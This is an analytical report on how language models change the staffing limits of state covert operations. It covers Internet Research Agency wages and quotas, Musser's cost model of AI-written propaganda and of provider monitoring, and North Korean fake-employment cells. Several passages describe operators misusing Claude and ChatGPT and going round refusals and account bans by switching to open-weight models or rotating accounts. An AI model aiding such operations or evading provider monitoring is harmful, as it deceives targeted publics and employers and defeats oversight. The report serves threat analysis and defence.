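# Language models and the manpower bottleneck in state covert operations

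## What limits the size of a covert operation

A covert operation is an activity that a state carries out or sponsors while hiding its role. Examples include using fake social media accounts to sway foreign opinion, stealing secrets, and, in North Korea's case, placing workers in foreign companies under false names to earn wages for the regime. These operations need people to write the posts, read the stolen mail or sit through the job interviews, and the state has to train those people and trust them with a secret. Every state has a limited supply of such people, and the limit this puts on an operation's size is the manpower bottleneck.

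Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write, translate and program. If a state can field only so many trained people, the effect of having a model do part of their work depends on which part it does and on what kept the state from adding people.

### Operators, personas and facilitators

US law defines "covert action" as attempts to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad while hiding the American role. The definition excludes activity whose main purpose is to collect intelligence (DeVine, 2022, *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*). DeVine also distinguishes covert operations, which hide the sponsor, from clandestine ones, which hide the activity itself. The line between influence and spying matters little for manpower, because both need people who know the target's language and can keep quiet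 about their employer. This report therefore uses "covert operation" to include espionage and secret revenue schemes.

An influence operation is a campaign to sway opinion while hiding who is behind it. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues, 2023) uses a similar definition and adds that the message may be true or false.

An operator is a person who does the daily work, such as writing posts or holding a job under a false name. The state need not employ operators directly. In *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026), OpenAI traced one group of accounts to what was probably a social media team at a private Chinese technology company whose clients were provincial governments. A persona is a fake or stolen identity that operators present to outsiders as a real, independent person. The company's operators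 posed as immigrants, students, mothers, clerks and investors living in the United States.

A facilitator is someone outside the core team who supplies identities, addresses, bank accounts or equipment, or who appears in interviews. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes a fake-employment scheme, similar to known North Korean ones, that needed facilitators as well as personas. Its operators used ChatGPT to write résumés for invented job applicants, then invented more personas to vouch for them. They also wrote posts to recruit real people who would lend their identities for background checks or keep employers' laptops switched on at home so that workers abroad could control them remotely. A place used this way is called a laptop farm.

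### The work inside an operation

Operations with very different aims share much of their work. *Phase-based Tactical Analysis of Online Operations* (Nimmo and Hutchins, 2023) divides online operations of every kind, from espionage to the sale of fake sunglasses, into ten phases that begin with acquiring assets and end with making the operation last. Even the simplest operation needs an internet address and probably an email account or phone number. Larger ones need websites, administrators, bank accounts and sometimes an office, such as the one used by a Russian troll farm.

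Nimmo and Hutchins wanted to help investigators find the phase at which to disrupt an operation, so they described behaviour that an outsider can observe. Sorting the same activity by the labour it takes gives eight tasks.

| Task | In an influence operation | In a fake-employment scheme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Direction | Choosing audiences and messages | Choosing employers and roles |
| Research | Following the target country's disputes | Studying job listings and companies |
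| Language work | Translating and sounding local | Writing and talking like a colleague |
| Content or technical work | Posts, articles, images, websites | The job itself, often programming |
| Identity supply | Accounts, phone numbers, profile pictures | Résumés, documents, referees, a local address |
| Money handling | Paying for hosting, advertising and placed articles | Receiving wages and moving them abroad |
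| Supervision | Setting quotas, checking drafts, rating staff | Assigning jobs and checking that workers deliver |
| Security | Hiding locations and links between accounts | Explaining away missed video calls and odd hours |

Espionage requires the same eight kinds of work, but it produces stolen documents instead of posts. Only some of this work consists entirely of text. A model can write a résumé, for example, but it cannot take delivery of a laptop.

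### Why adding people is hard

Goldstein and colleagues say one of the main limits on an influence operation is resources, meaning how many propagandists the sponsor can hire and how many accounts it can obtain.

Training covert operators takes time because they have to learn both the work and the cover story, and small mistakes can expose them. Investigators have identified fake accounts by a misused idiom, a repeated grammatical error, or a backtick where a native writer would type an apostrophe. Such mistakes were a risk for staff at the Internet Research Agency, the Russian company that paid people to pose as Americans. Operators posing as software developers also need to be able to develop software. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, claimed in 2025 that AI had removed this limit for North Korea. States seldom publish how long they train covert operators, so outsiders have little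 evidence for checking such claims.

Even rich countries that recruit openly struggle to find enough people who speak foreign languages. GAO's *Foreign Language Proficiency Has Improved, but Efforts to Reduce Gaps Need Evaluation* (2017), an audit for the US Congress, found that in September 2016, 23 percent of the State Department's overseas posts with a language requirement had officers who did not meet it. The share was 37 percent in the Near East. These figures are ten years old and concern diplomats. Finding speakers is, if anything, harder for a covert service, since they must also pass its security checks.

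Pay and supervision also limit an operation's size. Every operator draws a wage and needs someone to assign the work, check it and deal with poor performance, and beyond a certain size the supervisors need supervising too. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) illustrates the office work involved with the case of a Russian-speaking operator in Bangui, the capital of the Central African Republic, who ran a propaganda operation through a local radio station. The operator had Claude draft employment contracts that demanded loyalty to the country's president and to Russia, along with job descriptions, scoring rubrics and a three-strike dismissal process. The operator then scored the staff's articles and asked Claude which employees to keep.

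Each extra person may talk, defect or make a mistake. Suppose that each of *n* people has the same independent chance *p* of exposing the operation in a given year. The chance that it stays secret for the year is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* is 1 percent, a figure chosen for illustration, a team of 10 has a 90 percent chance of staying secret for the year, a team of 100 has a 37 percent chance and a team of 300 has a 5 percent chance. Real services limit the damage from a leak by telling each person as little as possible, but mistakes are common. Anthropic found Iranian operators who hid behind foreign phone numbers and private network connections but told Claude their own cities, institutions and roles. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes how a single user linked to Chinese law enforcement exposed a programme with hundreds of staff by asking ChatGPT to polish its status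 reports.

In both of these cases, the operators revealed themselves to the company that owned the model. A state that replaces a staff member with a commercial chatbot has one fewer person who might leak the operation, but the company that runs the chatbot can read the work.

### What a language model and an agent are

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large amount of text. According to Goldstein and colleagues, developers start with a neural network containing up to hundreds of billions of adjustable numbers, then train it by changing those numbers step by step so that it gets better at predicting the next word. Further training on a small set of examples can teach it to follow instructions or do a particular job. Goldstein and colleagues compare using the result to texting a remote employee who can sort tweets by mood, write new ones, summarise a document or produce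 simple code. That comparison overstated what models could do in early 2023, when they lost coherence over long passages and could write only about 1,500 words at a time.

Language models can now do more of the work in a covert operation, largely because of agents. An agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser or a command line, by software that lets it act, read the result and choose its next step without a person typing each instruction. The hacking cases described by Anthropic vary in how much the model did. Some operators only asked Claude to help write malicious software. Others had it run commands inside victims' networks while a person decided on each target. In the most automated cases, groups of agents broke into several organisations in parallel for hours or days with very little supervision, though people still chose the targets and reviewed the results.

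Where the model runs also matters. An AI provider can see how customers use a model it runs for them. But anyone can download the files of an open-weight model and run it privately, where its developer can't see how they use it.

### Fewer people, more work, or new skills

Claims that AI "replaces" covert operators run together three different effects.

Language models can let fewer people do the same work. Anthropic describes a Chinese unit that gathers intelligence on religious affairs and once had many teams of analysts. It is now a single office that uses an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month.

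A model can also let the same people do more, without replacing any of them. At several Russian state media outlets, individual staff members used Claude as a sub-editor in existing newsrooms, and according to Anthropic this let one person produce far more than they could have unaided.

Language models also let people do work they previously lacked the skill for. An operator aligned with the Chinese government, who knew no Arabic, spent several days trying to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur fighters there. Claude drafted the messages in the regional dialect, translated the replies as they came in, and played an Arabic-speaking expert to check whether the approach was convincing. Without the model, the operator would have needed a linguist.

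A smaller staff means fewer potential defectors, while a larger output from the same staff leaves more for investigators to find. New skills mostly change which targets a state can reach. The evidence for these three effects differs in quality. When Anthropic writes that a task would otherwise have taken a whole team, it is estimating what would have happened without the model, which nobody can observe directly.

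A state that adopts AI does not necessarily shrink its staff, and a government with people to spare may use models in addition to them. According to Chinese status reports that OpenAI read, one province had 300 operators and other provinces had equivalent teams, which together ran thousands of accounts. The same reports described using AI for monitoring, profiling, translation and writing. OpenAI could not verify all of this, but it found online activity that closely matched parts of it.

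### Counting personas and measuring reach

One way to track these changes is personas per operator, the number of active personas divided by the number of people running them. An office where 20 operators run 200 personas has a ratio of ten. The ratio rises to 20 if the office halves its staff and keeps every persona, or if it keeps its staff and adds 200 personas. Determining whether anyone became redundant therefore also requires knowing the headcount.

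The number of operators is usually harder to establish than the number of personas, because accounts with an AI provider don't correspond one-to-one with people. Anthropic found one person in Bangladesh rotating through 29 Claude accounts to produce fake news, and OpenAI suspected that several operators in a Chinese group had shared one ChatGPT account. A persona that posts a slogan twice a week also takes far less effort to run than one with a manager, deadlines and colleagues, so it makes little sense to compare the number of personas per operator in a comment network with the number in a fake-employment scheme.

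A large number of personas may still reach nobody. The usual measure of how far an influence operation spreads is the Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo set out in 2020 in Brookings' *The Breakout Scale*. It has six categories:

- **One:** the operation stays in one community on one platform.
- **Two:** it reaches one community on several platforms, or several communities on one platform.
- **Three:** it reaches several communities on several platforms.
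- **Four:** mainstream media amplify it.
- **Five:** celebrities, political candidates or other prominent people amplify it.
- **Six:** it triggers a policy response or other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

OpenAI placed the Chinese company's campaign in Category One, and Anthropic placed the radio operation in Bangui in Category Four. Investigators do not always apply the categories strictly. Anthropic placed the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three because its videos appeared on several platforms, but found no evidence that they had reached a wider audience. On Nimmo's definition, the operation looks closer to Category Two.

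The scale also measures spread, which is not always the goal of an operation. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that it misses operations that work by building relationships or settling into a community, where a small audience may be enough. The scale is useless for espionage and fake employment, which depend on nobody outside noticing them.

### Who reports these cases and what they can see

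Most of what the public knows about covert operators' use of language models comes from AI providers. A social media platform generally notices a campaign once its posts are circulating. Anthropic can sometimes watch operators plan the campaign, pick targets and draft the material, but it loses sight of the campaign once it goes live and has to rely on outside research to learn what became of it. Providers also have to tell abuse from ordinary use, and a spy's request to translate a paragraph looks the same as a student's. For that reason, OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) stresses patterns of behaviour over single exchanges with the model.

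Different investigators see different parts of an operation. Nimmo and Hutchins note that platforms and technology companies tend to see its infrastructure most consistently, such as the internet addresses behind its accounts, while independent researchers working from public material are better at tracking its behaviour across platforms. Security firms study intrusions and malicious software. Governments can compel records and bring charges, as the US Justice Department did in 2023 when it accused Chinese police officers of harassing dissidents through fake accounts. The best-supported cases combine evidence from several of these sources. Anthropic found the Bangui operator after a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a research project that had investigated the radio station and independently confirmed who was involved.

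Attribution means identifying the person, organisation or state behind an operation, and establishing how certain that identification is. Anthropic linked one campaign to officials of the United Arab Emirates with high confidence, but had only low confidence that the operator who did not know Arabic was a contractor for Chinese state security.

Reports from AI providers can undercount the people in an operation because providers see only those who log in. Anthropic removed one account in Bangui, but the operation behind it included a radio station with many employees, some of whom may never have used Claude. Anthropic also says that it publishes its most notable and novel cases, which are not typical.

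Operators who use open-weight models may not appear in these accounts at all. In October 2025, the Chinese user whose status reports OpenAI later read asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, the Japanese politician who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused. About two weeks later, the user asked for help with the wording of a report on the campaign, which is how OpenAI learned that it had apparently gone ahead without ChatGPT. Other reports from the same user described teams running Chinese open-weight models on their own machines.

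## The Internet Research Agency and the cost of human writers

Before language models, a state that wanted thousands of social media posts a day had to pay people to write them. The Internet Research Agency in St Petersburg did this from 2013, with money from Yevgeny Prigozhin, a businessman whose companies also held Russian government catering contracts. The agency is a useful baseline because US investigators obtained its emails and accounts, and several former employees described the work to reporters.

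### Staff, shifts and quotas

Robert Mueller, the special counsel who investigated Russian interference in the 2016 US election, found that the agency grew from seven departments in 2013 to eighteen a year later. His report for the U.S. Department of Justice lists bloggers, commentators, two night shifts and a department for the United States, known as the "translator" department. It also lists finance, human resources, graphics, analytics and IT, so the agency's headcount includes people who did not write posts.

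Estimates of the Internet Research Agency's headcount run from 250 to 600. The low figure comes from the Russian news outlet RBC, as reported in Meduza's *Russian journalists publish massive investigation into St. Petersburg troll factory's U.S. operations* (2017). The high figure, for 2014, comes from a BuzzFeed article that Musser used to estimate wages in *A Cost Analysis of Generative Language Models and Influence Operations* (2023). The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, in a report on Russian social media campaigns, repeated an estimate of 400 for 2015 and quoted a former employee who remembered 300 to 400. Meduza's *Translators, psychologists, and inventors* (2018) cites records that put the staff at about 500. The estimates may differ partly because the staff grew and shrank. Sources probably also differed in whom they counted, since the agency belonged to a larger programme,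 Project Lakhta, which also targeted Russians, Ukrainians and people in the European Union.

The figures for the American department agree better. In its indictment, *United States of America v. Internet Research Agency LLC*, the U.S. Department of Justice counted more than 80 employees there by about July 2016. RBC counted 80 to 90 at that year's peak and about 50 by October 2017, according to The Moscow Times' *Kremlin Troll Factory Methods and Figures Revealed* (2017). The two accounts conflict on when the American campaign began, which RBC dated to March 2015. Prosecutors said the department existed by April 2014 and that two employees toured nine US states that June to gather material.

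In 2015 the agency's staff worked 12-hour shifts in nearly 40 rooms while managers watched them on CCTV. The American department had day and night shifts to match US time zones, and its managers handed out lists of US holidays. Writers elsewhere in the agency started the day with "technical tasks", which gave them a news topic and the conclusion their posts should reach. They mixed these posts with ordinary ones about cakes or music. Managers penalised people who missed their quotas or recycled old posts, and in the American department they also checked whether the writing sounded American.

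Ludmila Savchuk, a former employee, had to produce five political posts, ten non-political posts and 150 to 200 comments per 12-hour shift, or 14 to 18 items an hour. Documents that hackers leaked in 2014 list a different target: 50 comments a day on news articles, six Facebook accounts with at least three posts each, and ten Twitter accounts with 50 tweets a day.

The closest thing to a baseline for personas per operator is sixteen accounts per employee. That figure was a target, and the ratio would be nearer ten if the same persona was used on both Facebook and Twitter. Dividing published account totals by the 90 people in the American department does not help much. RBC knew of 118 accounts and communities, or 1.3 per person. Facebook and Twitter later identified 470 Facebook, 170 Instagram and 3,814 Twitter accounts, or almost 50 per person, but the agency built these up over several years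 and other departments may have run some of them.

Output on Facebook fell far short of the leaked target. The 470 accounts made 80,000 posts between January 2015 and August 2017, about 82 a day, which five people meeting the quota could have written. Either the staff ignored the quotas or they spent most of their time on other platforms and other work.

### Wages and budget

Two former employees told the Guardian in 2015 that pay depended on skill. One earned about 45,000 rubles a month (roughly $700), while English-language writers could make up to 65,000 ($1,000). RBC reported that the American department paid writers 55,000 rubles, administrators 80,000 to 90,000 and managers 120,000, according to Nextgov's *Russia's Troll Factory Also Paid for 100 Activists in the US* (2017). Meduza cited a range of 80,000 to 120,000 from the same investigation, but that range probably omits the writers.

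The best evidence on the budget comes from the chief accountant's records. *United States of America v. Elena Alekseevna Khusyaynova* (Holt, 2018), an FBI agent's affidavit, put Project Lakhta's spending at about $12 million in 2016 and $12.2 million in 2017. This fits the budget of about $1 million a month that Meduza attributed to the agency. The money paid for rent, proxy servers, advertising and online videos as well as salaries, and only some of it was spent on operations aimed at the United States.

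RBC put the cost of the whole American operation at $2.3 million. If that covers two years, as RBC's figures for advertising and for paying American activists do, then 90 writers at $1,000 a month would account for $2.16 million. This is a rough check, because the department did not have 90 people for the whole period and some earned more, but it suggests that most of the money went on staff. RBC's figure for social media promotion was about $120,000.

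### Musser's cost model

Micah Musser, a researcher at Georgetown University, used Russian wages and quotas to estimate how much a language model could save a propagandist. His model covers the cost of producing one more short post, in three ways:

- A person writes it by hand. If *w* is the hourly wage and *L* the number of posts a person writes in an hour, each post costs *w*/*L*.
- A model writes it and nobody checks it. The post costs *IC*, the inference cost, which is the price of running the model once.
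- A model drafts it and a person reviews it. Reviewing is *α* times as fast as writing, so each draft costs *w*/(*αL*) + *IC*. Only a share *p* of the drafts is usable, so each usable post costs (*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p*.

Full automation is always the cheapest of the three methods on Musser's numbers. He estimated that a post costs 44 cents on average by hand and about one cent by machine. An operator recovers a fixed set-up cost *FC* after *FC*/(*w*/*L* − *IC*) posts, or about 2,300 posts if setting up the model costs $1,000. But Musser thought that in 2023 most operators would still want a person to approve each post, except in campaigns meant only to distract, where quality hardly matters.

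Drafting with a model and reviewing by hand is cheaper than writing by hand when

(*w*/(*αL*) + *IC*)/*p* < *w*/*L*.

Multiplying both sides by *p* and dividing by *w*/*L* gives the share of usable drafts at which the model starts to save money:

*p* > 1/*α* + *IC* × *L*/*w*.

The first term is the reviewer's time and the second is the price of the model. If reviewing is five times as fast as writing and the model is nearly free, an operator can discard almost four drafts in five and still spend less than it would on human writers.

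Musser did not know the true values, so he drew 10,000 random combinations from ranges: $1.41 to $9.53 for the wage, 5 to 25 posts an hour, a speed-up factor of 2 to 10, and $0.0006 to $0.024 per draft. On average, the model started to save money once 25 percent of drafts were usable, and 95 percent of the combinations gave a threshold between 12 and 51 percent.

### A worked example

The midpoints of the ranges are a wage of $5.47 an hour, 15 posts an hour, a sixfold speed-up and one cent per draft. The posting rate fits Savchuk's quota well. The wage looks high, since $700 a month for 160 to 240 hours of work is about $2.90 to $4.40 an hour, though Musser adjusted his figures for inflation.

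Writing by hand then costs $5.47/15, or 36.5 cents a post. Reviewing a draft costs a sixth of that, 6.1 cents, and the model adds one cent, for a total of 7.1 cents. Dividing this by 36.5 gives a threshold of 19 percent. Musser's average is higher, at 25 percent, because slow reviewers raise the average by more than fast ones lower it.

If 75 percent of the drafts are usable, each usable post costs 7.1/0.75, or 9.4 cents, a saving of 74 percent. The formula also gives the saving in people, which matters more for the manpower bottleneck. A reviewer gets through *αL* drafts an hour and keeps a share *p* of them, so one reviewer does the work of *αp* writers, or 4.5 here. Reviewing speed has a large effect, as the table shows with everything else held fixed.

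| Speed-up (*α*) | Usable share needed to save money | Cost per usable post if *p* = 75% | Reviewers needed to match 100 writers if *p* = 75% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 53% | 25.6 cents | 67 |
| 4 | 28% | 13.5 cents | 33 |
| 6 | 19% | 9.4 cents | 22 |
| 10 | 13% | 6.2 cents | 13 |

*α* also has the weakest support. Musser took his range from studies of programmers who used AI to complete code, because nobody had measured the speed-up for propaganda. The speed-up and the usable share depend on each other, since a reviewer who edits more drafts until they are usable raises *p* but works more slowly.

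Musser estimated that if 75 percent of a language model's drafts were usable, a campaign of ten million posts would save an average of $3 million (95 percent range: $430,000 to $9.4 million), or about two thirds of the cost of writing. Few states have published that many posts. Musser used the fake accounts Twitter disclosed between October 2018 and December 2021 to estimate that Serbia, Saudi Arabia and Turkey had each passed ten million tweets, while Russia had posted about five million. These are probably undercounts, but on the disclosed figure Russia would have saved about $1.5 million over three years, while Project Lakhta alone had been spending $12 million a year.

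### What monitoring adds to the cost

An AI provider can make its model more expensive to abuse by finding and closing the operator's accounts. Musser gives each draft a probability *λ* of detection and each detection a penalty *P*, the cost of the time a worker spends getting around the ban. He put that time at half an hour to two hours, for an average cost of $6.84. The share of drafts that must be usable for the operator to save money then rises to 1/*α* + (*IC* + *Pλ*) × *L*/*w*.

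If the provider catches less than 0.1 percent of drafts, the extra cost is negligible. It would have to catch about 4 percent to make an operator who can use 75 percent of the drafts go back to writing by hand. That estimate is very uncertain, with a 95 percent range of 0.9 to 12 percent.

That calculation assumes the operator's only alternative is human writers. An operator who can download an open-weight model will switch to it much sooner. Musser found that ideal monitoring could raise the cost of a campaign of ten million posts by up to about $3.5 million if no open-weight model was available, but by less than $250,000 if one performed 90 percent as well as the commercial model.

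He also gives a higher figure elsewhere in the paper, $740,000, for a commercial model with 75 percent usable drafts and an open-weight model with 70 percent. This is hard to reconcile with his formula, which gives about $67,000 at the middle of his ranges and at most about $930,000 anywhere within them. Yet he reports a 95 percent range that reaches $3 million. The lower estimate seems more reliable, and it suggests that monitoring is even less effective at raising costs.

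Musser also considered adapting an open-weight model through further training. If this cost $600 and the result matched a commercial model whose provider caught one draft in 1,000, it would pay off after about 130,000 posts. Training a new model from scratch for $4.6 million would be worthwhile only above roughly 410 million posts, so he concluded that states had little reason to build their own propaganda models.

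However, *P* covers only the cost of regaining access. A provider may also publish what it has read, as OpenAI did with the Chinese status reports. Such exposure could harm a state far more than the loss of two hours of a clerk's time, and Musser's model has no term for that harm.

### Prices and reliability since 2023

Musser used prices from June 2023, when OpenAI charged $0.00006 per token (a word or part of a word) for the largest version of GPT-4 he considered. A 40-token post therefore cost about a quarter of a cent. Several generations of models have replaced GPT-4 since, but the price of a short post matters little. In the worked example, a free model would lower the threshold only from 19 to 17 percent, because the reviewer's time makes up most of the cost.

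A model's price matters more where labour is very cheap. In 2022 Cyber Front Z, a Russian operation with apparent links to the Internet Research Agency, offered a reporter $1.41 to $2.78 an hour to write 200 comments per shift, or roughly ten cents a comment. If a model's drafts cost one cent each and a person could review them six times as fast as writing comments, 27 percent of the drafts would have to be usable to match that cost.

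The assumption of 40 tokens per post is now more outdated than the assumed price. It fits a model that writes one comment on request, but an agent that reads a discussion, looks up what its persona said last week and revises its reply uses far more. At the 2023 price of GPT-4, 10,000 tokens would have cost 60 cents, which is more than a person charged for the post in the worked example. The cost of an automated persona now depends on both the price per token and how much work the agent does for each post.

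Musser did not fix a value for *p*, the share of a model's drafts that are usable. For one illustration he assumed 85 percent for GPT-3.5 and 100 percent for GPT-4. As loose support he cited an experiment in which GPT-3, an older model, wrote 18 propaganda articles, 16 of which stayed on topic. His requirement that a person approve every post now looks dated. The agents in Anthropic's most automated hacking cases needed very little supervision, and breaking into a network is harder than writing a comment. If a person checks only one post in ten, reviewing takes about a tenth of the time, and the number of writers no longer limits output much.

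The usable share also depends on whether the language model refuses requests. If it refuses all of an operator's requests, *p* is zero, however well it writes. The campaign against Sanae Takaichi apparently went ahead after ChatGPT refused to help, as Musser's model predicts when other language models are available. The value of *p* in a real covert operation is hard to observe because an AI provider sees the drafts but usually not which of them the operator posts.

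### Costs outside the model

Facebook counted about 200,000 posts from the Internet Research Agency on Facebook and Instagram. At Musser's figure of 36.5 cents per post, writing them would have cost $73,000, or 3 percent of RBC's figure for the agency's American operation. Tweets and comments account for some of the rest, as does work that Musser's model does not cover.

Much of that work went into setting up accounts. The agency registered hundreds of email accounts under false names and rented servers in the United States to hide where its staff were. Employees also used the stolen social security numbers of real Americans to open PayPal accounts. Musser notes that maintaining a large network of fake accounts often costs more than writing the content. He leaves this cost out of his calculation because he assumes the propaganda office already has a network.

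Building an audience took labour too. According to leaked targets, each Facebook account had to gain 500 subscribers in its first month. Staff tracked likes and reposts, bought advertising, and asked the administrators of large American political groups for publicity. They also recruited real people. RBC counted about 100 American activists who received support from the agency and 40 rallies in US cities. The U.S. Department of Justice described employees paying one American to build a cage on a flatbed truck and another to play Hillary Clinton in prison uniform. A model could write the recruitment messages, but people would still have to build the props and appear at the rallies.

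Musser compares only costs, so his estimate leaves out the benefit of better writing to an operator whose staff write stilted English or paste the same text into many accounts. For a state short of linguists, that benefit may be worth more than the saving in wages.

Finally, propaganda offices may not try to save money. Musser notes that a department whose status depends on its headcount has a reason to avoid automation, and that success is hard to measure, which weakens the pressure to cut costs. He also doubts that operators look for the cheapest method, since they often settle for an easy one. In April 2023, networks of Twitter accounts were already posting ChatGPT's standard refusal message, apparently because nobody had checked the output. They were using ChatGPT even though, by Musser's estimate, adapting an open-weight model would be cheaper for fairly small campaigns.

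### The 2023 forecast

Musser also co-wrote the forecast that Goldstein and colleagues published in January 2023. They expected cheaper text to bring in more propagandists and to favour firms that sell propaganda as a service. They also expected larger campaigns, new tactics such as personal conversations with targets, and more persuasive messages that would be harder to detect.

The users that AI providers have since reported fit the forecast about who would use the models. They include a private Chinese company and a single person in Bangladesh. It is harder to show that language models brought them into the business, because states were already paying private firms for influence operations. According to a study that Musser cites, those payments came to at least $60 million between January 2019 and November 2020.

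Some operations have grown, including some in which a single account ran hundreds of personas, but states still use human staff. Even with AI, one Chinese province reportedly had 300 operators, more than three times as many as the Internet Research Agency's American department had at its peak.

Goldstein and colleagues imagined new tactics such as chatbots that generate personal messages in real time. The closest match so far is the attempt to recruit informants in Syria with Claude's help, though a person still directed those conversations.

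The prediction that language models would make content more persuasive has been a less reliable guide to impact. Better English did not bring the Chinese company an audience, as one would expect if distribution limited the company more than writing did.

It is difficult to judge whether propaganda has become harder to discover, because nobody can count the operations that investigators missed. Goldstein and colleagues reasoned that varied text would remove a common clue, the same passage copied across many accounts. That was sensible, but propagandists who use a commercial model leave a new clue, the drafts, which the model's provider can read.

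They were also unsure when easy-to-use text generators would reach the public, and whether propagandists would need purpose-built models. ChatGPT had made such a tool publicly available by the spring of 2023. The operators AI providers have described used general-purpose models, either commercial or open-weight.

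## North Korea's remote IT workers and the people who support them

North Korea's remote IT workers take programming and design jobs at foreign companies under false names and hand over most of their pay to the regime. The sponsor of propagandists such as the Internet Research Agency's writers has to decide how many it can afford, but a North Korean operator who holds a job brings in more money than it costs to field them. The regime therefore has reason to field as many operators as it can train, trust and place.

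The operators hide partly because the UN Security Council ordered member states in 2017 to send home, by December 2019, every North Korean earning income on their territory. *The DPRK's Violation and Evasion of UN Sanctions* (2025), by the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, is the fullest public account of the workers who stayed abroad or left North Korea later. Eleven governments, including those of the United States, Japan and South Korea, run the team, which replaced a disbanded UN panel of experts.

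The scheme is older than ChatGPT. *Responding to the Evolution and Global Expansion of the DPRK IT Worker*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, dates the fake freelance profiles to about 2017 and says the pandemic made remote jobs easier to get. The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team describes developers from one North Korean company, Chonsurim, who had worked for the same American firm for eight years by November 2024. They must have been able to do much of that work without a chatbot.

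### Training and life in a team

Outsiders know less about how North Korea selects and schools these workers than about how they live abroad. Moranbong University sends talented graduates, often from well-connected families, to the hacking units of the Reconnaissance General Bureau, the country's main foreign intelligence agency. IT workers may come through similar schools, but much of their training happens on the job. Chonsurim rotates its staff in Laos in stages so that experienced workers can teach newcomers technical skills and English before going home. Adding people this way is slow because it takes time from the operators who could be earning the most.

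Each team has a manager, who sets earnings targets and makes sure everyone has identity documents and accounts to receive pay. Officers of the Ministry of State Security watch over some teams to reinforce ideology and deter defections. The teams therefore need trusted people who do not themselves earn money from employers.

Kyonghung Information Technology Exchange Company, in the Chinese border city of Dandong, has 15 members, including its director. They live together in the dormitory of a clothing factory and work in teams of four, mostly building gambling websites. One member might write the software that tracks payments while another designs the pages. According to the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team, a site typically brings in $5,000 for development and $2,000 to $5,000 a month for maintenance.

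Larger companies also make their workers compete. The U.S. Justice Department's *Fourteen North Korean Nationals Indicted* describes two linked companies, one in China and one in Russia, that together employed at least 130 IT workers. The companies called these workers "IT Warriors" and held "socialism competitions" with prizes for the top earners. Superiors ordered some workers to bring in at least $10,000 a month.

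### Parent agencies and headcounts

Several state and party agencies run the scheme. Chonsurim belongs to the Ministry of National Defense, and Kyonghung belongs to Office 39 of the ruling party. Korea Mangyongdae Computer Technology Corporation, which has teams in two Chinese cities, is part of the Ministry of Atomic Energy Industry. The Munitions Industry Department controls Ryugyong Technology Company, whose staff have also tried to buy drone parts. The Reconnaissance General Bureau has IT workers too. These agencies keep part of the earnings, so each has a reason to run its own teams.

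The Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team published the following estimates for early 2025, which it calls conservative.

| Location | Low estimate of IT workers | High estimate of IT workers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| China | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| North Korea | 450 | 1,200 |
| Russia | 150 | 300 |
| Laos | 20 | 40 |
| Equatorial Guinea | 5 | 15 |
| Guinea | 5 | 10 |
| Nigeria | Not given | Under 10 |
| Tanzania | Not given | Under 10 |
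| Cambodia | Unknown | Unknown |

It put the total outside North Korea at 1,000 to 2,000. Adding the workers at home gives 1,450 to 3,200. The UN panel's estimate for 2023 was higher, at 3,000 to 10,000 abroad, while one of the eleven governments thought there were about 3,000 abroad and 1,000 at home in 2021. Some of the difference may be a real decline, because China sent groups of workers home in 2024 and North Korea has been expanding its facilities for working from inside the country. But the ranges are this wide mostly because the workers are hard to count.

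The number of IT workers in Russia may have grown since then. North Korea planned to send more than 40,000 labourers of all kinds there in 2025, and estimates of the number of IT workers among them ranged from 350 to 1,800. They might not earn much. One contract for 25 IT workers in Vladivostok promised an average salary of at least $1,200 a month, or about $360,000 a year for the group.

Workers inside North Korea can probably earn about as much as those abroad. They are harder for foreign governments to reach, but they depend more on facilitators to find them jobs and move their money. They therefore lose more when police arrest a facilitator.

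### Personas and job applications

Before applying for jobs, an operator needs a persona with a work history and documents. Teams can rent accounts from real people or buy documents. Several teams bought passports, utility bills and university diplomas from a forger in Pakistan.

One operator can run many personas at this stage. In late 2024, Google's security firm Mandiant found a North Korean running at least 12 across Europe and the United States, using some as job references for others. Operators can also hold several jobs with fewer personas. Operators at Ryugyong kept jobs at more than eight companies under at least two personas, and an operator in Laos worked for at least three American companies in June 2024. The number of jobs per operator is therefore a better guide to workload in fake employment than the number of personas per operator.

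### The cell that Nisos infiltrated

The best evidence of how a team divides its work comes from Nisos, an American firm that investigates threats from employees and job applicants. In June 2025 a man who presented himself as an AI architect in Florida applied for a job there. Nisos' *Exposing a Fraudulent DPRK Candidate* (2026) describes how background research and pointed interview questions identified him as a suspected North Korean operator. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms*, investigating his application eventually let Nisos see inside an active cell.

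In June, Nisos (2026) described a group in which administrators, managers and team leads supervised up to 22 operators. The operators sent at least 166,893 job applications in about nine months and received at least 76 offers. TechRadar also reports more than 21,645 interviews, and says that members talked on Discord, a chat platform, tracked performance on dashboards and dealt with identity brokers.

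These totals imply about 28 applications per operator every day, including weekends, and one offer for every 2,200 applications. A person using templates could send 28 a day, so the volume alone doesn't prove that AI wrote them, although the cell did use AI tools. The interview figure is harder to believe, because it implies about five interviews per operator every working day and one offer for every 285 interviews. It may include automated screening or written questionnaires as well as conversations with recruiters.

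An operator averaged about three and a half offers over the nine months. Sending more applications is cheap, but somebody still has to get through the interviews and then keep the job. Nisos found that the cell divided this work in three ways:

- A local person took the job and appeared as the employee, while an operator did the work. They split the salary equally.
- An operator both posed as the employee and did the work, which kept the most money in the cell.
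- An operator posed as the employee and passed the work to a third party, whom the cell called a "bidder".

The first arrangement replaces the operator's face and voice, and costs half the wage. The third replaces the operator's technical labour, so one person can hold more jobs than they could do alone. Both show that North Korea could get around a shortage of skilled, presentable operators by paying people outside the state rather than using a language model, although each outsider added to the risk of a leak.

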